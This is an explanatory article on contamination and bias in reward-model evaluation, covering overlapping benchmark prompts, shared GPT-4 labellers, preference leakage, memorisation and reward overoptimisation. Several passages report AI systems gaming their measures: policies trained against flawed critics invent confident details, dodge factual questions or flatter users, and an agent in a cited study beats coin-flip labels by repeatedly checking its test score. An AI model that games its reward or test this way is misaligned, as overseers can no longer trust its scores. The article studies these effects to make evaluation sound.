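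Removing pairs can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to overlap. Liu and colleagues later filtered their data for quality, using manual inspection and several language models, and critics trained on a subset of 66,000 pairs scored 94.9 and 96.3. They suspect that many of the matching pairs expressed preferences that differ from RewardBench's. If so, the original critics could have gained a little from seeing test prompts but lost more from the labels attached to them.

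A better experiment would train one critic on Magpie Ultra without the 5,000 matching pairs and another without 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, then score each separately on test prompts with and without matches. If the overlap had helped, the first critic would do worse than the second mainly on the prompts with matches, a pattern that averages by category can't show.

### Overlapping prompts and overlapping labels

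Lambert's script compares only prompts, not answers or labels, so it also flags training pairs that don't help a critic choose between the test's two answers.

Suppose a test pair asks how to descale a kettle, and the correct choice is an answer that recommends vinegar over one that recommends bleach. A search of prompts would treat all of these training pairs alike:

| Training pair with the same prompt | What it teaches about the test pair |
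|---|---|
| The same two answers, with the same label | The verdict itself |
| A new vinegar answer beats a new bleach answer | The fact that decides the verdict |
| A friendly vinegar answer beats a curt vinegar answer | Nothing useful |
| A detailed bleach answer beats a brief vinegar answer | The wrong verdict |

The Magpie Ultra pairs almost certainly don't belong in the first row, because Llama wrote new answers and the new labels came from ArmoRM's scores. How much the pairs would help the critic on the test depends on the task. A maths problem usually has one correct result, so a pair in which a correct solution beat an incorrect one would teach the critic most of what it needs for the test. A pair in which ArmoRM preferred the incorrect solution would mislead it. For a request to write a story, knowing which of two other stories won helps much less.

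A count of matching prompts shows how much of the training data deserves a closer look, but it is a poor measure of how much a score is inflated. To find leaked verdicts, developers have to search the answers too. A long answer that appears word for word in both the training and test data is much stronger evidence of a leak than a shared prompt, since two writers seldom produce the same long text independently. Even that search would miss subtler links between the two sets, such as answers written by the same model or labelled by the same people.

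### A test that doesn't need the training data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Skywork's second series of critics, eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Skywork trained them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. People labelled a small part of the data with the help of search engines and other tools. Language models labelled more by following similar human-labelled examples, and critics trained on these labels helped to filter the rest.

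The flagship, the strongest critic, also trained on pairs that the filtering had discarded, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. It averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open critic in the comparison averaged 73.8, despite having 70 billion parameters.

Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, thought these results looked too good to be true. He was particularly surprised that a small critic that outputs a single number had nearly matched the best reasoning models on JudgeBench, since those models write thousands of words to answer its hard questions. Skywork hadn't released the 2025 training data, so Wang couldn't search it for test prompts.

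He changed the test instead. JudgeBench has 154 multiple-choice items about general knowledge, and their prompts all end by telling the model to repeat the letter of its answer five times, as in "KKKKK". This helps a program find the answer but has nothing to do with which answer is right. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five letters from the answers, which still named their choice earlier on. He then tested five Skywork critics with 8 billion parameters:

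| Critic | Original items | Instruction deleted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 flagship (Llama) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| 2025, without the swapped pairs (Llama) | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| 2025, without the swapped pairs (Qwen) | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024, before cleaning (Llama) | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024, after cleaning (Llama) | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

All five critics did worse, so the deletion probably made the items somewhat harder. The five deleted letters were also at the end of the answer, where these critics usually compute their scores, so removing them might affect any critic. The flagship's extra loss still needs explaining. It went from leading the second critic in the table by 5.8 points to trailing it by 3.2.

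That second critic is a good control because it started from the same language model and trained on the same 26 million pairs. The most obvious difference is the swapped pairs, so something in those pairs probably led the flagship to rely on the five letters. Copies of JudgeBench items would have that effect, because the critic could learn which string of letters won for each question.

But there are explanations other than leakage. The swapped pairs might have contained many other multiple-choice questions with a similar answer format, in which case the flagship would have learned to use the format without being trained on any JudgeBench questions. A critic can also be fragile simply because it was trained on few answers that end the way the edited ones do.

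The numbers are also small. The flagship lost a net 21 of the 154 items, and the other critics lost 7 to 9. Wang doesn't report how many verdicts changed in each direction, and if many changed both ways, a difference of 12 to 14 items would be less convincing. He also tested only Skywork critics, so we don't know whether other developers' critics would normally show a five-point drop too, or whether a drop that size is already a sign of fitting to the benchmark.

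The test also gives some evidence that Skywork's critics improved from one series to the next. The second critic in the table led the cleaned 2024 critic by 15.0 points before the deletion and 16.2 points after it, so dependence on the five letters can't explain the improvement.

Wang calls contamination possible but not definite. He is also a competitor, as the first author of both HelpSteer2 papers. The flagship beat his team's 70-billion-parameter critic, which averaged 71.6 on the seven benchmarks. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though the test is simple, and his scores on the original items are within three items of those Skywork published for the same 2025 critics.

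Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to careful selection and labelling. They started the 2025 collection from the cleaned version of their 2024 data. In an experiment with an early version of the new collection, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting critic, while adding filtered pairs gave steady gains. If leaked test items in the public data were enough to raise the scores, adding the unfiltered pairs should have raised them too. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because correcting wrong labels would make any leaked items more useful.

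Wang also raises the possibility that Llama 3.1 had already been trained on some of the test material before anyone turned it into a critic. Removing matches from the preference data wouldn't undo that. He points out that Llama made a much better critic than the newer Qwen3 model of the same size. His largest gaps, 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, seem to come from comparing Qwen with the flagship, which had extra data. With the same data, the published gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. These are still large, but Ahrabian and colleagues found differences of up to 16 points between starting models trained on identical ratings, so a gap alone is weak evidence of contamination.

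In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the Skywork critic in the second row of the table to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's score on a writing test rose from 50.4 to 58.7, but its score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, fell from 57.1 to 56.1. Their own reward, which combines rubrics, an overall grade and code-based checks, raised the two scores to 59.3 and 69.2. The two rewards were only a point apart on RewardBench 2, at 84.1 and 85.1. The comparison is uneven because Weng and colleagues' reward relies on a much larger judge, and the experiment doesn't test for contamination. The writing gain still suggests that the Skywork critic learned something real about writing.

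### What each method misses

Every way of looking for contamination has characteristic errors:

| Method | What it misses | What it flags by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Any change of wording | Very common prompts, such as greetings |
| Shared run of seven words | Paraphrases and very short prompts | Stock phrases and standard instructions |
| Embedding similarity above a threshold | Looser paraphrases | Prompts that differ in one decisive detail |
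| Paraphrase check by a language model | Pairs that nobody shortlisted for checking | Similar questions with different answers |
| Perturbation test, like Wang's | Leaked knowledge that survives the change | Critics that are merely sensitive to wording |

An n-gram search misses paraphrases like this one. Suppose the test prompt is:

> A shop sells kettles for £24 each and offers a 25% discount. How much do three kettles cost?

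And the training prompt is:

> Three kettles normally cost £24 apiece. What is the total with a quarter taken off?

The answer to both prompts is £54, so a critic that learned it from one could use it on the other. But the prompts don't share even three words in a row. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, cites earlier evidence that string matching can miss paraphrased test items. A language model can reword a prompt in a moment, so anyone who wanted to hide a copy could do it easily.

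The search also misses exact copies of prompts shorter than seven words. For example, "How do I descale a kettle?" has six words, so the search can't match it, however often it appears in the training set. An exact-match search would find it, which is a good reason to run both.

Wang says n-gram matching can also fail when the options of a multiple-choice question are shuffled, or labelled "a." instead of "A)". Lambert's script would ignore the new labels because it discards punctuation and single letters, but it could miss a shuffled question if the question and the options were all short.

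Matches that reveal nothing about the test answer are just as easy to produce. If a training question about volcanoes and a test question about contract law both ended with JudgeBench's request to "please duplicate that letter five times in a single string", the script would flag the training question. Removing every such match could strip out a whole category of useful training data. But Wang's result suggests that a critic may learn to depend on this kind of sentence, so keeping the matches could give it practice in the test's format.

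Embedding similarity is meant to catch rewordings. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) used it to check data for routers, which decide whether a strong or a cheap language model should answer a prompt. They discarded every test example that had a similarity of 0.95 or more to any example in the training data.

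Discarding test examples doesn't change the training data, so it avoids the problem that made Skywork's retraining hard to interpret. But two teams with different training data get different test sets, so their scores are no longer comparable.

A threshold of 0.95 is also strict. Ong and colleagues matched each test prompt to its most similar training prompt, and the average similarity was 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.48 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. After they added about 1,500 questions from MMLU's validation data to the training set, the MMLU average rose only to 0.57, but all four of their routers did better on MMLU. Training data can therefore improve test results even when its average similarity to the test prompts is far below the threshold. Most of that help is legitimate, because the routers learned to handle a kind of question, but there is no natural cutoff between resemblance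 and copying.

A language model can judge whether two prompts ask for the same thing, which should catch the kettle paraphrase, but there are too many pairs to check them all in practice. Comparing RewardBench's 2,985 prompts with 80,000 training prompts takes about 240 million judgements, and comparing them with 26 million takes almost 78 billion. A developer therefore has to shortlist pairs first, probably by embedding similarity with a threshold well below 0.95, and the language model can't catch any paraphrase that the shortlist leaves out.

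Perturbation tests work even when the training data are secret, and they measure an effect on the score rather than how similar two texts are. But they only detect whether the score depends on the details the tester chose to change. If a critic had memorised that the correct answer to a JudgeBench question was "mitochondria", deleting the five-letter string that gives the answer choice wouldn't affect its score, but rewording the question or shuffling the options might.

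Searching the training data for test prompts can't detect information gained through test scores. Prasad and colleagues built a task in which the correct labels are coin flips, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%. An agent that repeatedly checks its score on the same test can still exceed 50% by keeping whatever happens to raise its score. Wang suspects that the Skywork team similarly chose its training data partly for how well it worked on the benchmarks, which would fit a critic to those benchmarks even if the training data shared no prompts with them.

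### A more selective rule

In 2026, Weng and colleagues compared 12,999 prompts for training a policy with the prompts of five benchmarks, using a procedure designed to avoid false matches. They removed a training prompt if it was identical to a test prompt apart from minor differences in form. They also removed it if it both passed an n-gram threshold set for that benchmark and shared a specific detail with the test prompt, such as a quoted title, a name or a long passage of source material.

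Under the second condition, prompts that share only a template do not count as matches. Two requests for a 500-word book review may share a dozen words, but they match only if they concern the same book. Weng and colleagues also chose not to count shared single words, because long writing prompts are full of the same academic expressions.

The rule removed 27 prompts, or 0.2%. All came from one set of writing prompts, and each matched one of two writing benchmarks. The 3,000 prompts invented by a language model produced no matches, unlike those in Magpie Ultra. The team asked the model for realistic decisions in named fields instead of giving it an empty conversation, which may have made it less likely to repeat prompts from memory.

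Lambert's script flagged 6.6% of Skywork's prompts, about 30 times the rate the other team found, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The teams searched different data for different test prompts, and only one of the searches counted a single stock phrase as a match. The more selective rule would miss a lightly edited maths problem with no names or titles in it, and maths problems were among the most common matches in the Skywork case.

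## Dependence that remains when the prompts are separate

A test set that shares no prompts with the training data can still be biased towards one critic. If the same labeller labels both, the labeller's mistakes appear in both, and a critic that has learned those mistakes scores higher for repeating them.

Suppose GPT-4 labels a test set and picks the wrong answer in 14% of the pairs. A critic that is always right scores 86%, while one that always agrees with GPT-4 scores 100%. Adding more pairs labeled by GPT-4 would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

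### The same labeller in training and test data

Something like this may have happened on RewardBench. In October 2024, the best critic that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had trained was slightly ahead of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter critic overall, at 94.1 to 93.8, but well behind it on the hard chat pairs, at 85.7 to 91.4. The team split those pairs by who had decided which answer was better:

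| Set of pairs | Who decided | Nvidia critic | Skywork critic | Skywork's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 | 2.2 |
| LLMBar, neighbor | People | 88.8 | 89.6 | 0.8 |
| LLMBar, natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 | 1.0 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 19.2 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 10.8 |

Skywork led the Nvidia critic by 3 pairs out of the 280 that people had judged, and by 23 out of the 176 that GPT-4 had judged. Skywork's training data included OffsetBias, a set of pairs that GPT-4 had judged, while the Nvidia critic learned from human labels.

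Wang, Bukharin and colleagues call the GPT-4 training labels only a possible explanation, and that explanation favours the critic they built. They point out that the LLMBar and MT-Bench teams had also noticed an advantage for models trained on GPT-4 data. But the two groups of pairs may test different faults, and the Skywork critic could be better at spotting those in the second group. Asking people to relabel those 176 pairs would settle the question, because Skywork's lead would be genuine if they agreed with GPT-4.

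About half a year later, much the same team was less cautious. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say that GPT-4's labels bias RewardBench towards critics trained on GPT-4's preferences, though their evidence is the 2024 analysis. They also report that in the maths pairs, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it under a heading. A critic whose training data followed the same convention could choose correctly without checking the maths.

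GPT-4 was a common labeller at the time. It labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used training sets, so many critics could have had the same advantage on those 176 pairs.

### Preference leakage

Developers may also train a policy on answers written by a language model and later use the same model to judge that policy. This can cause preference leakage, in which a judge overrates a policy because the policy learned from data that the judge, or a related model, generated (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Preference Leakage*).

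The judge can be related in three ways to the model that generates the data. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from that model or trained it on that model's output. Or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT, which usually share a design and much of their training text.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. They used versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B without chat training, because that training might have exposed them to other models' answers. The students answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the models that had taught each pair of students compared the pair's answers.

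Write $W_{ij}$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to judge $i$'s student. The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's verdict on its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' verdicts:

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o's Mistral student had a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student with GPT-4o as the judge, and 36.8% with Gemini as the judge. The first figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student had a win rate of 63.2% with Gemini as the judge, which is 16.9% above that student's average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which here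 is 18.3 points.

Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a positive score by itself. The results varied greatly with the pair of judges:

| Judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
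| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Li and colleagues call the problem widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 questions, Gemini was also found to be the most biased judge, and Llama the least. The scores near zero don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair, because two judges with the same preferences would give the same verdicts and produce a score of zero even if people disagreed with both.

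Leakage was weaker when the relation was more distant. These averages come from Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiments, a student of the judge wrote the training answers for a second student. The bias was almost as strong after this extra step, even when the two rounds used different prompts. The last row is harder to interpret because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker and may give more random verdicts, which push the score towards zero.

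The bias seems to come mainly from the text that students imitate. When the generators only chose between pairs of answers, and the students learned from those choices through DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This suggests that sharing a labeller causes less bias than sharing a writer, at least for policies, although DPO and ordinary fine-tuning differ in other ways too.

When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance, so they didn't need to recognize the answers to favor them. A small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their source. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For GPT and Gemini, removing the characteristic style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and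 Gemini, each change cut the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

There is much less evidence from real leaderboards. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with a leaderboard based on human votes. Three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three models are too few to conclude much from.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that trained critics have a similar bias. They trained critics from three families of language model (Qwen, Llama and OLMo) on the same set of comparisons. Relative to a separate measure of quality, the critics overrated answers from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations more than critics from the other families did. This bias is small, but it could reverse the ranking of two policies that are close in quality.

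### Answer-writing models and recruitment waves

A critic can also learn patterns that come from how a data set was collected, instead of learning what makes an answer useful. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such patterns in two sets of human preferences. In PRISM, 21 models wrote the answers to people's opening messages, while in the other set, which they call COMMUNITY, a single Llama model wrote all the answers.

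They measured how much a critic's verdict on a pair depends on having trained on that pair. For each data set, they trained 25 critics on different subsets, arranged so that each pair was in the training data of 20 critics and held out from the other five. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference between the two groups:

$$\text{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{trained on}\big]}_{\text{training score}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{held out}\big]}_{\text{generalisation score}}$$

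Here $p(y_c \succ y_r)$ is the probability the critic gives to the choice the person made. If the 20 critics that trained on a pair give that choice 95% on average, and the other five give it 40%, the pair's memorisation score is 0.55. A high score means that the critics did not learn to get this pair right from the rest of the data.

Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small network to predict these scores from details of the user and differences between the two answers in each pair, such as their length, tone and source. Apart from the strength of the person's preference, the best predictors were features of how the data was collected.

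In PRISM, the important feature was which model had written each answer. The critics weren't given the models' names, but they consistently scored some models' answers higher than others', presumably because they recognised the style. They had learned which models usually win and memorised the exceptions, so when a less favoured model's answer won, critics did moderately worse than usual if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they hadn't.

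In COMMUNITY, the critics did much worse on held-out pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these people joined in a second recruitment wave, which the data set's creators added to include more people with less education. Their English and topics were similar to everyone else's. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the result to the recruitment wave, but the two groups overlap too closely to separate the effect of the wave from that of education.

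In both data sets, the critics applied a general rule that longer and more complex answers are better, and had to memorise the pairs in which the simpler answer won. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some in which the winning answer was a single word.

A random split would hide a critic's reliance on the habits of particular models. Suppose model M beats model N in 70% of comparisons, and M opens every answer with a summary. A critic that always chooses the answer with the opening summary scores 70% in training. It also scores 70% on a random test set, because the same two models wrote the test answers in the same proportions, so the test shows no sign of overfitting. The failure appears only when a third model opens a bad answer with a summary.

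Keeping each user's data on one side of the split, as Ouyang and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem. Verhoeven and colleagues also split by user, but the same 21 models had answered everyone, and the critics still favored some models over others for users absent from training. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend testing on answer-writing models or groups of users that are absent from training. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used seven models to write its test answers. Using several models makes a test less dependent on any one of them, but those models may still have written much of a critic's training data.

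The study probably exaggerates how much an ordinary critic memorises, because its critics trained for three passes over the data although they did best on validation data after one. But stopping after one pass wouldn't necessarily keep a critic from relying on a crude rule about length or style, which it can apply to new pairs without memorising any individual pair. The study's critics were also small, with 1 billion parameters, though a partial repeat with 3 billion gave similar results. The findings are associations, so they don't prove that a model's style caused the critics' errors.

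### Scoring a policy with the critic that trained it

The dependence is strongest when developers evaluate a policy with the critic they used to train it, because training also rewards answers that the critic mistakenly rates highly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes how the policy can move towards the kinds of answer that the critic judges unreliably. Separate evaluation prompts don't prevent this, because a policy that has learned to write such answers will write them for new prompts too.

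Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement in 2022, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They replaced people with a fixed "gold" critic, whose scores they treated as the truth, and trained a second critic, the proxy, on comparisons the gold critic had labelled. They then optimised a policy against the proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. This let them measure quality at every stage without paying people to judge each new set of answers.

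The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. To describe the curve for reinforcement learning, let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one, which measures how far training has changed the policy's answers. The change in gold score is then approximately:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, including its size. Early in training, the gold score rises roughly in proportion to $d$. As $d$ grows, the logarithm reduces the benefit of each further step and eventually makes it negative. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

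$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0, \qquad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the curve looks like this:

| Divergence, $d^2$ | $d$ | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

In the last row of the table, the gold critic rates the policy no higher than before training, although the proxy gives it its highest rating. A developer with only the proxy would therefore choose this version over the third, which the gold critic rates highest. Under the formula, the gold rating always returns to its starting level at $e$ times the distance at the peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence there.

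Best-of-n followed a different formula. An online summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reports that reinforcement learning changed the policy much more than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimisation. In the experiments, a penalty on divergence could keep a policy from going too far along the curve, but it didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

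*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate critic. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but about the same error as a quadratic in $d$. This is stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for the logarithm. The effect of the amount of training data is also unclear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect.

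### A plateau instead of a fall

In an October 2026 experiment, Wang, Du and colleagues found a large gap between the two scores but almost no fall in the gold score. They used separate prompts to train the critics (20,000), train the policies (10,000) and evaluate them (1,000). The gold score was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter Skywork critics in the 2025 series. It also determined the training labels for the much smaller critics used to train the policies.

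They measured what share of a policy's gain on its own critic was missing from the gold score:

$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

Here $\Delta z_p$ is the gain on the critic used in training and $\Delta z_g$ is the gain on the gold score, both in standard deviations. A policy that gained 2.0 on its critic and 1.2 on the gold score would have an index of 0.4. The index is 1 if the gold score doesn't change and more than 1 if it falls.

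In the first run the team describes, the index rose from 0.07 after 50 steps to 0.39 after 600, and almost none of the later gain in the critic's score appeared in the gold score. Across all the runs, the gold score fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues credit the penalty on divergence with limiting the fall, which was larger in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. A developer therefore can't rely on a visible collapse in quality as a sign that something has gone wrong.

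The policies also learned different faults from different critics. The team asked them factual questions, and also asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist:

| Policy | Critic used in training | Gain missing from gold score | Factual questions not answered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | – | 21% | 95% |
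| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen critic gave higher scores to confident details, so policies trained with it invented them nearly every time. The Llama critic came to give higher scores to answers that avoided the question, often by explaining how to look up the answer. The Llama policy trained with it answered 2% of the factual questions correctly, down from 35% before training. Both critics had the same pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs, 79.8%, so neither fault could be detected from that figure.

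### Why a second critic is only a partial check

An obvious remedy is to train one critic for the policy and another for evaluation. If both learn from the same labels, their scores can be written as:

$$r_1 = u + b + e_1, \qquad r_2 = u + b + e_2$$

Here $u$ is actual usefulness, $b$ is the error that the two critics share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors particular to each. For example, if the labels favour long answers, both critics will learn to favour them too. Training a policy on $r_1$ can raise $u$, $b$ and $e_1$. Suppose the policy's score from the first critic rises by 1.0, of which 0.40 is actual usefulness, 0.35 is shared error and 0.25 is the first critic's own error. Its score from the second critic rises by 0.75, which is closer to the real gain of 0.40 but still almost twice as large.

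The experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues shows that a second critic is useful but has limits. Before any reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty for the two policies. The Llama critic showed no such preference on the Qwen policy's answers. A developer who had checked the Qwen critic against the Llama critic would probably have noticed the problem, even though both had learned from the same comparisons.

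The same check would have missed sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. When a question suggested a wrong answer, both critics scored answers that accepted the suggestion about as highly as answers that didn't, although the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for those that accepted it. The gold critics had determined the training labels, so the labels weren't necessarily wrong about sycophancy. But the prompts rarely contained false suggestions, so both critics had few examples to learn from. Critics can therefore share an error because their data lacks relevant examples, as well as because it contains mistakes.

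It helps to build the second critic on a different base model, because Wang, Du and colleagues cite earlier evidence that critics with the same pretraining make correlated errors. Their own gold score has this weakness, since the two gold critics are built on Qwen and Llama models, like the critics under test, and their scores correlate at 0.925. If all of these critics overrate the same kind of answer, producing more of those answers would look like a real improvement on the gold score, so the missing share of 41% to 66% could be too low. Language models from an unrelated family agreed with the gold score on about 86% of a sample of pairs, but the researchers didn't check the gold score against people's judgments.

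### When shared structure is legitimate

Some developers would reply that a test should resemble the critic's future work. If a company's critic will only choose between drafts from one fixed model, for the same customers, then the right test uses new requests from those customers and new drafts from that model. Testing the critic on drafts from a model excluded from its training would measure it on a task it will never face, and would probably underestimate its performance.

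This reply also makes the PRISM result look less damaging. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the critics' preferences between models correlated with people's. If people find model M's answers more useful, recognising M's style helps a critic predict which answers people will prefer, as long as the answers still come from M and the same competing models.

That condition usually fails in reinforcement learning, because the critic changes the policy. If M's opening summary earns a higher score, the policy will learn to use it in every answer, and the summary will no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. This is less likely with best-of-n, which only selects from answers the original policy writes. When Wang, Du and colleagues trained the Qwen policy with the Qwen critic, formatting accounted for 35% of the extra score that the gold critics didn't support, compared with none when they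 used the same critic for best-of-n.

The reply works less well when the same labeller produces both the training and test labels. A developer who wants a low-cost model that imitates GPT-4's judgements can reasonably test it on GPT-4's labels. But if the critic is supposed to predict what people find useful, GPT-4's mistakes will still matter when people use the system, however closely the test resembles the training data.

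## How to build and keep an independent test set

A test score supports a claim about new cases only if the test cases are new in the way the claim requires. Each claim needs its own held-out group:

| The critic works on | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| New prompts | Every label for the test prompts and their near-copies |
| New users | Everything that came from the test users |
| Answers from new models | Every pair with an answer by a test model |
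| New people's judgements | Every label from the test labellers |
| Future requests | Everything after a chosen date |

The most common mistake is to shuffle the labelled pairs and put a random 10% in the test set. Suppose there are five pairs for each prompt. A test pair's prompt is absent from training only if the other four pairs also landed in the test set, so the chance that the prompt occurs in training is:

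$$1 - 0.1^4 = 0.9999$$

Nearly every test prompt is then one the critic has trained on. Even with two pairs per prompt, the figure is 90%.

The same problem arises when users or labellers appear in both the training and test data. Prasad and colleagues reproduced it with artificial data in which each row belonged to an entity, such as a user. The target was the sum of a function of the row's features, an offset specific to the entity, and noise. A model could look up the offset for any entity in the training data, which improved its score on a test with the same entities but did not help with new ones.

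Splitting by answer-writing model loses a lot of data, because each pair usually contains answers from two models. Suppose 21 models wrote the answers, as in PRISM, and every two models were paired equally often. Holding out three models leaves 153 of the 210 combinations for training, or 73%. Only three combinations (1.4%) pair two held-out models. The other 54 can't be used for training, but they can form a second test in which one answer comes from a held-out model.

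Holding out individual labellers may not be enough if one company trained them all. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used more than 6,400 labellers from two companies for HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of about 40,000 comparisons. Labels from one company clustered around calling one answer "better" than the other, while labels from the second clustered around a tie. The researchers suggest that the first company may have trained people to give stronger verdicts. But the second company labelled only the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier. People from both companies could label the same prompts to test whether training explains the difference.

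A cutoff date has to be later than everything the critic learned from, including the text used to train the underlying language model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a coding benchmark that keeps collecting problems from three competition websites and accounts for their release dates when testing models. People also ask old questions again, so checking for near-copies is still necessary even with a late cutoff.

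A developer who wants to make several of these claims should report a separate score for each group. If a critic gets 80% on new prompts answered by familiar models and 72% on new prompts answered by new models, its accuracy may depend on patterns in the familiar models' answers. The new models' answers may also be harder to judge, which the developer can check by having people label both groups.

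### Dividing the data

The following procedure keeps prompts separate, and the developer can add the other restrictions to it:

1. Normalise the prompts by standardising capitals, spaces and punctuation. Set aside stock instructions such as "answer in 200 words", but keep numbers, which often distinguish one maths problem from another.
2. Link prompts that are near-copies, using several of the detection methods described earlier. "How do I descale a kettle?" and "What gets limescale out of a kettle?" should be linked.
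3. Treat all prompts connected by a chain of links as one cluster, and assign whole clusters at random to the parts in the table below.
4. Freeze the test data and log every use of it.

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Critic training | Fit the critic's weights |
| Critic selection | Choose settings, saved versions and ways of combining scores |
| Critic test | Measure the chosen critic |
| Policy training | Supply prompts for the policy to answer |
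| Final human evaluation | Let people judge the finished policy's answers |

A false match does less harm here than when deleting contaminated data, because it only puts two unrelated prompts in the same part. But if prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together, and a common phrase can pull thousands of prompts into one cluster. The developer should read samples from the largest clusters and tighten the matching rule if the prompts have little in common. A new prompt that matches an existing cluster should join it. If it matches both a training cluster and a test cluster, discarding it is safest.

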